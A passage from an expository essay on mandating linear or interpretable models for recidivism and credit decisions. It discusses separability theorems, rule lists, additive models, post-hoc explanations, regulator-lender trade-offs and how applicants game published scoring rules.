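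SLIM's software computes a minimum number of errors from such groups. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) and *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) do the same to speed up their searches for lists of if-then rules and for decision trees. For the Broward records with twelve features, the minimum is about 2,200 errors, or 32 percent of the people. Ning and colleagues used six yes/no features, which allow at most 64 different records, so on average more than 110 people share each one.

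*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the news organisation ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders when it compiled the Broward data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on overall accuracy, and correcting it would not remove the overlap. If the correction removed reoffenders from the group of 852 at the same rate as from the whole dataset, about 375 would remain alongside the 310 who did not reoffend. The best rule would then misclassify about 45 percent of the group.

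If the records also included each man's date of birth and home address, probably no two would be identical, and some boundary could separate the men who reoffended from the others. That boundary might not help predict whether another man would reoffend.

### A pattern that every flat boundary misses

A flat boundary can fail even without overlap, when the features completely determine the outcome. Suppose a parole board records whether each prisoner will live with his family and whether his victim was a stranger rather than a relative. Suppose also that men who hurt a stranger don't reoffend if they live with their families, because they have support, and that men who hurt a relative don't reoffend if they live elsewhere. Everyone else reoffends. A man then reoffends when exactly one of the two facts holds, a pattern that computer scientists call XOR, short for "exclusive or".

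Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if a fact holds and 0 if it doesn't. A linear classifier that predicts every case correctly would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b such that:

- w₁ + b > 0, to flag men for whom only the first fact holds
- w₂ + b > 0, to flag men for whom only the second holds
- b ≤ 0, to clear men for whom neither holds
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, to clear men for whom both hold

Adding the first two lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist. If the four groups are the same size, the best linear rule classifies three of them correctly, or 75 percent of the men. Two short if-then rules would classify all of the men correctly.

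The version with many features is called parity, where the outcome depends on whether the number of facts that hold is odd or even. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it to show that data can have no overlap between outcomes and still have no simple explanation. Any two records with opposite outcomes differ on at least one yes/no answer, but a decision tree needs more than 100,000 nodes to be right 60 percent of the time on 20 features.

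XOR and parity show that having many features isn't enough to make a linear boundary accurate. They give little evidence of how often such patterns occur in records about people. In the 15-state recidivism data, age and prior arrests hardly interacted.

### Cover's theorem

Even if the outcomes were pure chance, a flat boundary could separate them, given enough features. The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many are enough. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considers N points and all the ways of giving each point one of two labels. There are 2^N such labellings. If the points are in general position, a flat boundary separates exactly this many of them:

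C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

Here d is the number of weights, and binom(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N−1. The formula applies to boundaries that pass through the origin, so for a rule with an adjustable threshold, d includes the constant b. General position means that every set of d points is linearly independent, so no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

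Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time:

1. Take a labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can separate. If one of the separating boundaries can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones.
2. If no separating boundary can pass through the new point, the old labelling leads to only one.
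3. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so the labellings that lead to two number C(N, d−1). Therefore C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

Starting from a single point, which has two labellings, and applying the last equation repeatedly gives the formula.

With two features and a constant, d is 3. For four points the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are XOR and its reverse.

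When there are twice as many points as weights, a flat boundary can separate exactly half of the possible labellings. If N = 2d, the numbers binom(2d−1, k) for k from 0 to 2d−1 add up to 2^(2d−1), and by symmetry the first d of them add up to half of that, 2^(2d−2). The number of separable labellings is twice this sum, 2^(2d−1), which is half of all 2^(2d) labellings.

For the 7,214 people in the Broward records, a flat boundary can separate half of the possible labellings when it has 3,607 weights, for 3,606 features and a constant. The share rises abruptly around that point. By Orhan's approximation, it is about 0.6 percent with 3,500 weights and about 98.6 percent with 3,700. With COMPAS's 137 features and a constant, the share is less than 10^−1,800.

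Real records are harder to separate than the formula predicts, because they are rarely in general position. Two people with identical records break the condition, and so do yes/no features, even when every record is different. Three yes/no features give eight possible records, which are the corners of a cube. With four weights, the formula gives 128 separable labellings out of 256, but the true number is 104, because some sets of four corners lie in one plane.

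But real outcomes aren't coin tosses. A later result on logistic regression shows that fewer features are needed if they carry some information about the outcome, though still far more than 137.

### Separating the past is not predicting the future

Suppose a small lender has records of 200 past loans, with 150 numerical facts about each borrower. If the records are in general position, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted without error. This would still be true if coin tosses replaced the borrowers' actual outcomes. A perfect fit to past loans is therefore no evidence that the boundary will predict the outcome of the next one.

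Rules with many features can still predict. In *curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern recognition blog 37steps, a teacher describes using Cover's result for 25 years to warn students against having more features than records. He stopped because neural networks and other methods often worked well in that situation. He argues that Cover's result is correct but doesn't apply to the problems his students would face, because it counts every labelling as equally likely, whereas in practice similar cases tend to have the same label.

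Recidivism records fall between the two extremes. Similar people tend to have similar outcomes, or no model would do better than chance, but the 852 men show how far the records are from dividing cleanly by outcome.

### Separating one point from the rest

Stochastic separation theorems seem to give much stronger support to the claim that high-dimensional data are separable. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, prove that if 2.7 million points are drawn at random from a ball in 100 dimensions, the whole set is linearly separable with probability above 99 percent.

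The proof uses the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If a flat surface cuts the ball just short of one of the points, at right angles to the line from the centre to that point, the slice beyond the cut holds such a tiny share of the volume that it probably contains none of the other points. The result depends heavily on the dimension. The same simple bound that allows 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions allows only 14 in 30 dimensions and guarantees nothing in 10.

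Gorban and Tyukin use "linearly separable" in an unusual sense. They mean that a separate flat boundary can cut off each point from all the others. The corners of a square meet this definition because a line can cut off any one corner, yet no line separates one diagonal pair of corners from the other, as the XOR pattern requires. To predict recidivism, a single boundary would have to put thousands of people who reoffended on one side and thousands who did not on the other.

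The theorems suit the problem their discoverers apply them to, which is correcting an AI system that has made a mistake. The system's situation when it made the mistake is one point, and the situations in which it decided correctly are the others. A simple linear rule can recognise that one situation and change the answer there without affecting the rest.

In *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020) state two general conditions on the data. Extreme values must be very rare, and no small region may contain a large share of the points. The Broward records clearly violate the second condition, because 12 percent of the people are at a single point. Grechuk and colleagues also warn that a dataset with many features may have few real dimensions. If 100 features rise and fall together, the points lie along a line and the data are one-dimensional.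 Recidivism questionnaires have some of this problem, because many of their answers overlap.

Their bounds allow the points to be spread much less evenly than in a ball, which greatly reduces the number of points they cover. In 100 dimensions they guarantee, with 99 percent probability, that each of 910 points has a flat boundary separating it from the others. In 50 dimensions the guarantee covers nine points.

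Later work on the same theorems found that larger groups are harder to separate. According to *Blessing of dimensionality at the edge* (2019), separation is easier if one of the two groups is concentrated in a very small volume, but this assumption is too restrictive in practice. The paper therefore splits the errors to be corrected into clusters and handles each cluster separately. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) finds that very simple classifiers are enough to correct a few errors, but that larger numbers call for new theorems that take account of clusters. People who reoffend are neither few nor concentrated in a small volume. In Broward County they make up almost half of the records and share many of their profiles with people who did not reoffend.

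### Adding features until the boundary is flat

If no flat boundary separates the data, a modeller can add features computed from the original ones. In the XOR example, a third feature, "both facts hold", is enough. The score x₁ + x₂ − 2 × both is 1 when exactly one fact holds and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 predicts every case correctly.

Cover's theorem also applies to features computed from other features, because it doesn't matter where the features come from. A sphere or another curved surface in the original features can be a flat boundary in their squares and products. According to Grechuk and colleagues, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt used the same idea in 1962 to prove that his perceptron, an early learning machine based on weighted sums, could solve any classification problem, at least on its training data.

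COMPAS's 137 features form 9,316 pairs. If a modeller adds the product of every pair, the model has 9,454 weights, counting the constant, for 7,214 people. If the enlarged records were in general position, a flat boundary could fit any labelling of those people, even a random one, so perfect accuracy on the training records would not be evidence that the model can predict reoffending.

Its explanations would also be poor. Each original fact would appear in 136 products as well as on its own, so no single weight would show a defendant with six prior arrests how those arrests counted. The contributions would still add up to his score, but most would belong to combinations such as "age times number of address changes". Changing one fact would change the value of more than a hundred features.

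Kernel methods calculate the boundary without writing out the long list of added features. The support vector machine in Dressel and Farid's study, which did no better than linear models, is a kernel method. A neural network usually learns its own features, and its last step is often a weighted sum with a threshold. The classes may be nearly separable at that step, but the weights apply to learned features that nobody has named.

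Some added features are easy to explain. "Lives with his family and hurt a relative" is a clear reason, and a parole board could publish it as a line in a point scale. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* shows that when a model is linear in more abstract features that people can still interpret, those features can be used to give stable advice about changing a decision. This works because the features are few and someone has given them a meaning, neither of which is true of the thousands of features that guarantee separation.

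Nor can any feature computed from the existing ones separate the 852 men, because their products, kernels and learned features would be identical too.

### No best weights when the data are separable

Perfect separation would create a problem for explanations even if a lender or court could achieve it. Logistic regression is fitted by finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable, and no such weights exist when the classes are separable.

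For example, suppose nobody with zero or one prior arrests was arrested again, and everybody with three or four was. A model could use the score s = w × (arrests − 2). With w = 1, it gives people with three arrests a 73 percent chance of a new arrest and people with one arrest 27 percent. With w = 2 the figures are 88 and 12 percent, and with w = 10 they are 99.995 and 0.005 percent. Each increase in w fits the records better, so no value of w is best, and the weight that software reports depends on when it stopped training.

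If a person with one arrest had been arrested again, a very large w would give that outcome a probability near zero, so the best w would be finite. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates the general theorem that logistic regression has a finite solution only if the two classes overlap.

Their own result concerns how many features it takes to remove the overlap. They assume that the features follow bell curves and that the outcomes really follow a logistic model. As the dataset grows, the chance that a finite solution exists jumps from almost 1 to almost 0 when the ratio of features to records passes a certain value. The value depends on two things:

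- **How common the outcome is.** If the features carry no information and half the people have the outcome, the jump comes at a ratio of one half, as in Cover's theorem. If 90 percent of people have the same outcome, it comes at 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 records of this kind, a finite solution always existed with fewer than 960 features and never with more than 1,120.
- **How well the features predict it.** The better they predict, the lower the ratio at which separation occurs, and it falls towards zero as the prediction becomes perfect.

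Recidivism models have an AUC of about 0.72. For features that predict this well and an outcome that half the people have, Candès and Sur's formula puts the jump to separability at about 0.45 features per person. For the Broward records, that is roughly 3,200 features, slightly fewer than Cover's 3,600 but more than 20 times as many as COMPAS collects.

The exact figures depend on the assumption about bell curves, which yes/no features don't satisfy. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of distributions and to other models for yes/no outcomes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the jump is sharp even for datasets of limited size.

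Linearly separable data can also be separated by boundaries with different directions, and the direction matters more for explanations than the size of the weights. Suppose that in a small set of past records, everyone who was arrested again had at least three prior arrests and had broken parole, while everyone else had at most one prior arrest and had never broken parole. A rule that flags people with more than two prior arrests and a rule that flags anyone who has broken parole are both linear, and neither makes an error on these records. Both rules flag a man with four prior arrests who has broken parole, but the only reason is his arrests under the first rule and his breach of parole under the second. Only the first rule flags a man with four prior arrests who has never broken parole.

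Cover calls a new case like the second man's ambiguous, because boundaries that perfectly fit the past records classify it differently. He calculated how common such cases are when the past labels are random but happen to be separable. With many features, almost every new case is ambiguous until there are more than two records per weight. About half are ambiguous with three records per weight, and about a tenth with eleven. The true share is probably lower, because real outcomes bunch together and Cover's calculation leaves this out.

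Modellers can get a single answer by using a penalty such as the one the 2023 paper studies. But as with arrests and convictions, the penalty, not the records, would then determine how the score is divided between the two reasons.

The argument for linear classifiers therefore can't rely both on full separability and on the weights as explanations. If a flat boundary divided the people without error, many sets of weights would do so, and each could imply different reasons for the predictions. Logistic regression has a single best set of weights for the Broward records because the classes overlap. That overlap is also why it is wrong for about a third of the people, and other sets of weights still predict almost as well.

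## Requiring linearity compared with other rules for explainable models

A regulator that wants people to be able to check predictions about them has alternatives to requiring linear models. It could accept any interpretable model, meaning one whose workings a person can follow. It could accept any model if the company adds a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Or it could test models' results without considering how they work.

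| Rule | What the affected person receives | What an auditor can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models only | Weights that are the same for everyone, and exact contributions | Every weight and every sum | Companies can move the complexity into the features, and some very simple models break the rule |
| Any interpretable model | The if-then rule or the curves that produced their result | The whole model | Nobody has agreed how long a model can be and still count |
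| Any model with post-hoc explanations | A list of reasons that summarises the model | Whether the explanations match the predictions | The summary can leave out what decided the case |
| Any model that passes outcome tests | No reasons, only evidence that the model works on average | Error rates and gaps between groups | One person's wrong record goes unnoticed, and bad results can be bad luck |

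The rules also apply at different times. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before a company trains its model, between training and use, and after use. A ban on complex models applies before anyone has seen what the data contain, while explanations and tests can apply to the finished model before it affects anyone. Gillis and colleagues consider this middle stage the main advantage of regulating algorithms, because nobody can fully examine a loan officer's judgement before the officer meets applicants.

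### Rule lists and small trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader goes through them in order and stops at the first one that applies. The 2018 paper that introduced CORELS, a program that finds such lists, gives this one for predicting a new arrest within two years in Broward County:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
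3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

A 40-year-old man with five prior offences can find his result with three checks and no arithmetic. His result is yes because he has more than three prior offences, and with three it would have been no. With a linear model that used 42 features, he would have to do 42 multiplications and add up the results, and the reason for his result would be spread over dozens of contributions.

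CORELS finds the list as follows:

1. It collects conditions that hold for enough people, such as "21 to 23 with two or three prior offences".
2. It grades each possible list by the share of people it gets wrong, plus a small penalty for every rule. With a penalty of 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the predictions of more than 0.5 percent of people to be worth adding.
3. It builds lists one rule at a time. If the opening rules misclassify someone, no later rule can change that, so those errors and penalties are the lowest grade that any list with this opening can get.
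4. If that minimum is already worse than the best complete list so far, it discards every list with the same opening. When nothing is left to search, the best list found is provably the best one for those conditions and that penalty.

No weighted sum of points for age, sex and prior offences can reproduce the Broward list. The list flags a 19-year-old man with no prior offences and a 22-year-old woman with two. It does not flag a 19-year-old woman with two or a 22-year-old man with none. The two pairs contain the same ages, sexes and numbers of prior offences, so their total points are equal whatever the points are. To match the list, both people in the first pair would have to score above the threshold and neither in the second, which would make the totals differ. A linear-only requirement on these three facts would therefore ban a model that most people could follow in seconds. A modeller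 could still meet the requirement by adding features such as "man aged 18 to 20".

The list's faults are also easy to see. It uses sex openly, it treats four prior offences the same as forty, and its prediction for a 23-year-old with three prior offences changes to "no" when he turns 24.

Decision trees are more flexible, because the second question can depend on the answer to the first. The usual software tries every possible question, keeps the one that best separates people by outcome, and repeats this within each group until the tree reaches a size limit. It never reconsiders an early question, so some newer methods search over whole trees, much as CORELS searches over lists. In the earlier example of a prison course that helped young people and harmed older ones, a tree would ask about age and then about the course, and get all four groups right. A tree with five levels can have 32 end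 points, so an auditor may have to read 32 paths, although an affected person answers only five questions.

In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is simplified. They started with an equation that predicts loan default and amounts to a weighted sum of the logarithms of 42 features. On their accuracy measure, which suits rare outcomes, guessing would score 0.10 and perfect ranking would score 1. Cutting the equation to seven features lowered the score only from 0.886 to 0.885, but turning those seven into yes/no conditions with whole-number points lowered it to 0.329.

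That second loss is probably larger than a point scale requires, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split each feature at its median instead of looking for the best cut-off. The high starting accuracy doesn't apply to loan applications, because the features include the interest received and the last payment, which a lender learns only after making the loan. The 36 respondents, mostly finance professionals and AI researchers, found all the simplified versions easier to understand than the seven-feature equation.

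### A curve for every feature

An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each weight with a curve:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + f₃(breaches) + …

In PATTERN, the federal prison tool, a man's general score falls by 7 points each time he enters an older age band. An additive model could subtract 15 points at 26 and 2 points at 51 if those values fit the data.

The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, which Microsoft Research developed. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works:

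1. The program fits a very small decision tree that uses only one feature, such as age, to the errors of the current predictions, and adds a fraction of the result to the score.
2. It does the same with the next feature and goes round all the features many times. Taking turns stops one of two correlated features from getting all the credit.
3. It adds up all the small age trees into a single curve, and does the same for every other feature.
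4. It looks for pairs of features that matter in combination and adds a table for each pair.
5. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves.

To make a prediction, the computer looks up the person's value on each curve and adds the results. As in a linear model, each curve's contribution is its height at the person's value minus its height at the reference value. But the effect of one more arrest now depends on how many the person already has, and someone has to decide how to divide the points from each pair table between two reasons.

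Liyanage and Thayasivam cite AUCs from the software's documentation. For predicting who earns over $50,000, the explainable boosting machine reached 0.928, boosted trees 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907. For heart disease, the figures were 0.898, 0.851 and 0.895. Fitting curves seems to help with income and make almost no difference for heart disease, although a logistic regression with well-chosen bands might have closed the gap on income.

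An auditor can read every curve, but a curve can be misleading about fairness. When Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned the income model to reduce the gap between predictions for men and women, sex fell from the fourth most important feature to the tenth, and the AUC stayed at 0.928. The drop in importance alone would not reassure an auditor, because marital status and working hours can carry some of the same information as sex.

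A regulator could also require that certain features affect the score in only one direction, for example that an extra late payment never improves it. Software can enforce this while building trees, even boosted trees with thousands of branches, by rejecting any split that breaks the requirement and limiting the splits below it. The requirement would have prevented the reversal that Cheon and colleagues found, where an applicant who cut credit use too far would have lost the loan. People would know that a change in the favorable direction couldn't hurt them, but not whether it would be enough to change the decision. The requirement does harm if the expected direction is wrong.

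### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box is either unnecessary or wrong. If it matched the black box in every case, it could be used as the model instead. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that it is wrong.

Rudin's example is COMPAS. Journalists fitted a simple formula to its scores and found that race seemed to matter even after they allowed for age and criminal record. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not use race at all. If its scores vary with age along a curve, a formula with a fixed weight for age will fit them poorly, and race can appear to explain part of the error. She also argues that a judge who can't see inside a model can't properly combine its score with other facts, some of which the score may already reflect.

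She proposes that nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model is equally accurate. A milder version would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would make it harder to claim that a complex model was necessary.

One reply is that explanations don't have to match the model everywhere to be useful. A person's SHAP contributions always add up to that person's score. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested how much more information explanations contain by trying to rebuild black boxes from them. For SHAP, they averaged many people's contributions into one curve per feature, added up the curves' values for each new case, and compared the totals with the black box's predictions.

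They also tested LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME generates many variations of the person's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the closest variations the most weight. Averaged over 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced 80 percent of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, and the LIME curves 54 percent.

The table shows how well each version predicted the real outcomes on the datasets with yes/no outcomes, such as whether a message was spam or a patient had diabetes. None of the datasets concerned recidivism or credit.

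| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model on the original features | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

These results partly support Rudin. Someone who has only the explanations can predict no better than someone with an additive model, and the additive model has no hidden part. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, if the features are independent, one curve per feature captures everything in a black box except its interactions between features, which no additive description can include.

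But the black box keeps those interactions and predicts slightly better because of them. A borrower it correctly approves benefits even if the explanation is incomplete. A borrower it refuses because of an interaction has the strongest complaint, since the listed reasons omit what decided the case. On recidivism records, nonlinear models gain only about 0.01 in AUC, so there is little benefit to weigh against that complaint.

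Auditors would also need a good way to grade explanations. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged some explanations and found that two common measures, which reward short or concentrated explanations, gave better scores to the damaged ones. A company could also cheat, because LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on artificial records. It could build a model that detects such records and treats them fairly while discriminating against real people.

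### A new linear rule for each person

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) proposes a method that scores each person with a linear model but isn't linear overall. It uses a tabular foundation model, which is a pretrained neural network, and fits an ordinary linear model to approximate the network's predictions for everyone. For each new person, the method finds the 400 past cases most similar to theirs in the network's representation and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The person's score uses the sum of the two models' weights.

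On four collections of test datasets, this method was 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, five to nine points more accurate than logistic regression, and about one to four points more accurate than explainable boosting machines. The contributions add up exactly to the person's score before the program converts it into a probability.

A lender could describe this method as a linear classifier, but it lacks most of what makes a linear classifier easy to explain. It can give two applicants different weights for the same late payment, so the lender can't publish a single table of weights. The contributions don't show how the method chose the 400 cases, and Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected that choice. If an applicant pays off a card, the method may choose different cases and apply different weights, so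 advice based on the old weights could fail. To exclude this method, a linear-only requirement would have to specify that everyone gets the same weights.

### What a regulator with a limited view should allow

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that banning complex models is usually inefficient even if the regulator can't understand them. In their theory, a lender builds a model, and a regulator has slightly different goals from the lender's, such as smaller gaps between groups or fewer defaults in a recession. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few features. It can either ban every model that such a regression can't fully describe, or allow complex models and dictate the weights in the regression.

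If the regulator dictates the summary, the lender follows it for that part of the model and chooses the rest. Suppose they disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which are a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. If the summary includes this feature, the regulator can set its weight and let the lender use everything else as it chooses, but if the summary covers only past defaults, the disagreement remains. Limiting the whole model to past defaults would remove the disagreement, but it would also discard all the useful information in the other features.

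The general condition for allowing complex models is

min_β E[(f − f* − x₁·β)²] < min_β E[(f* − x₂·β)²]

Here f is the lender's preferred prediction, f* is the regulator's, x₁ holds the features in the summary, x₂ holds the features a simple model could use, β is a list of weights and E is the average over applicants. The left side is the disagreement that the summary can't capture. The right side is what the regulator loses by using a simple model. If the uncaptured disagreement is typically 3 percentage points of repayment probability and a simple model typically misses the regulator's preferred prediction by 10 points, the ban does more harm than good. A ban makes sense when the disagreement is large, or so complicated that the summary misses most of it.

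Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 518 variables to predict repayment over two years, and approved everyone with a predicted chance of at least 85 percent. The models did not use race, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses to measure gaps in approval. The simple model was a linear regression on five features, and each summary also used five.

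| Lender's model | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants, in percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.093 |
| Linear model with five features | 1.79 | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, summary of the features that best predict repayment | 0.87 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, summary of the features that best predict minority status | 0.04 | 0.103 |

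The complex models with a dictated summary beat the simple model on both measures. The regulator nearly closed the gap by asking about the features most related to the problem it cared about, whereas most explanation methods pick the features that best describe the model overall.

A model with five features out of 518 leaves out most of the information, and the comparison can't separate that loss from any loss caused by linearity, so the results don't show that linear models in general do worse. The regulator also needs to know what the summary of its own ideal model would look like. The researchers found this out by training that model themselves, but few regulators could do that for every lender.

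The theory also leaves out the affected person. The summary goes to the regulator, and under the theory's assumptions neither side gains anything if a refused applicant can check the result. If being able to check has value, it counts in favor of the simple model and would make a ban worthwhile in more cases.

### Judging models only by their results

Outcome tests let companies use any model, and an auditor doesn't need to understand it. But the results depend on more than the model. If defaults rise, the lender may have taken reckless risks, or a recession may have begun. In an August 2021 draft, Blattner and colleagues argue that punishing lenders for results alone would make even well-meaning lenders too cautious. A lender might refuse every risky applicant in case the economy got worse, or turn away qualified people from one group in case applicants from another turned out weaker than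 expected.

Testing a model on past records before the lender uses it avoids some of this, because the regulator can judge the model by what the lender knew at the time. But those records don't show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

A model can pass every outcome test and still be wrong about a person whose file contains someone else's arrest, and that person would have no reason to suspect the error. Outcome tests are therefore a poor substitute for explanations, although they can reveal group differences that no individual explanation would show.

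### What people do once they know the rule

If a linear rule is published, applicants can work out the cheapest way to pass. If feature j is worth w_j points per unit and changing it costs c_j dollars per unit, an applicant gets the most points per dollar from the feature with the highest w_j/c_j. For example, someone might pay off a credit card just before applying and run up the debt again the next week.

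If everyone can afford the same amount of change, the lender can simply raise the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and any applicant can gain up to 5 points through such changes. Raising the pass mark to 75 restores the original result, because exactly those who really deserved 70 or more can reach it. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld point out that a linear classifier can therefore be as accurate after people respond to it as before. This depends on equal costs, though. An honest applicant with 72 points who changes nothing now fails, and so does one who can't spare the money.

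With nonlinear models, raising the threshold may not be enough. Suppose a boosted-tree model refuses applicants who use 50 to 60 percent of their credit limit, because borrowers in that range really do default more often, but approves applicants on either side. An applicant at 55 percent can get approved by paying off a little debt or by borrowing a little more. If everyone in such a range can move out of it, the model no longer refuses any of them.

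Small areas of approval cause the opposite problem. Suppose a lender wants to approve only applicants within a distance of 3 from some ideal profile, and people can move a distance of up to 5. Even if the lender approves only the ideal profile itself, everyone within 5 can reach it. An approved circle of radius r becomes one of radius r + 5 after people move, so the final radius can never be less than 5. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that people's responses make some boundaries impossible for any model, including neural networks that could otherwise draw any boundary. A flexible model's accuracy advantage on old records may therefore shrink once people respond to it.

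Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable solution. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who can't see the current rule and aim for an average of past ones, as students do when they look up earlier admission cut-offs. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than if it had published the rule. The multiple grows with how long applicants remember old rules and how many different records people can alter to look the same. The result assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly, which is far from true of credit or recidivism.

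Recidivism scores are harder to game because people cannot undo past arrests. The main exception in PATTERN is the points for completing programmes. A prisoner who takes a course only for the points changes his score, but he changes his risk only if the course works for people who attend for that reason.
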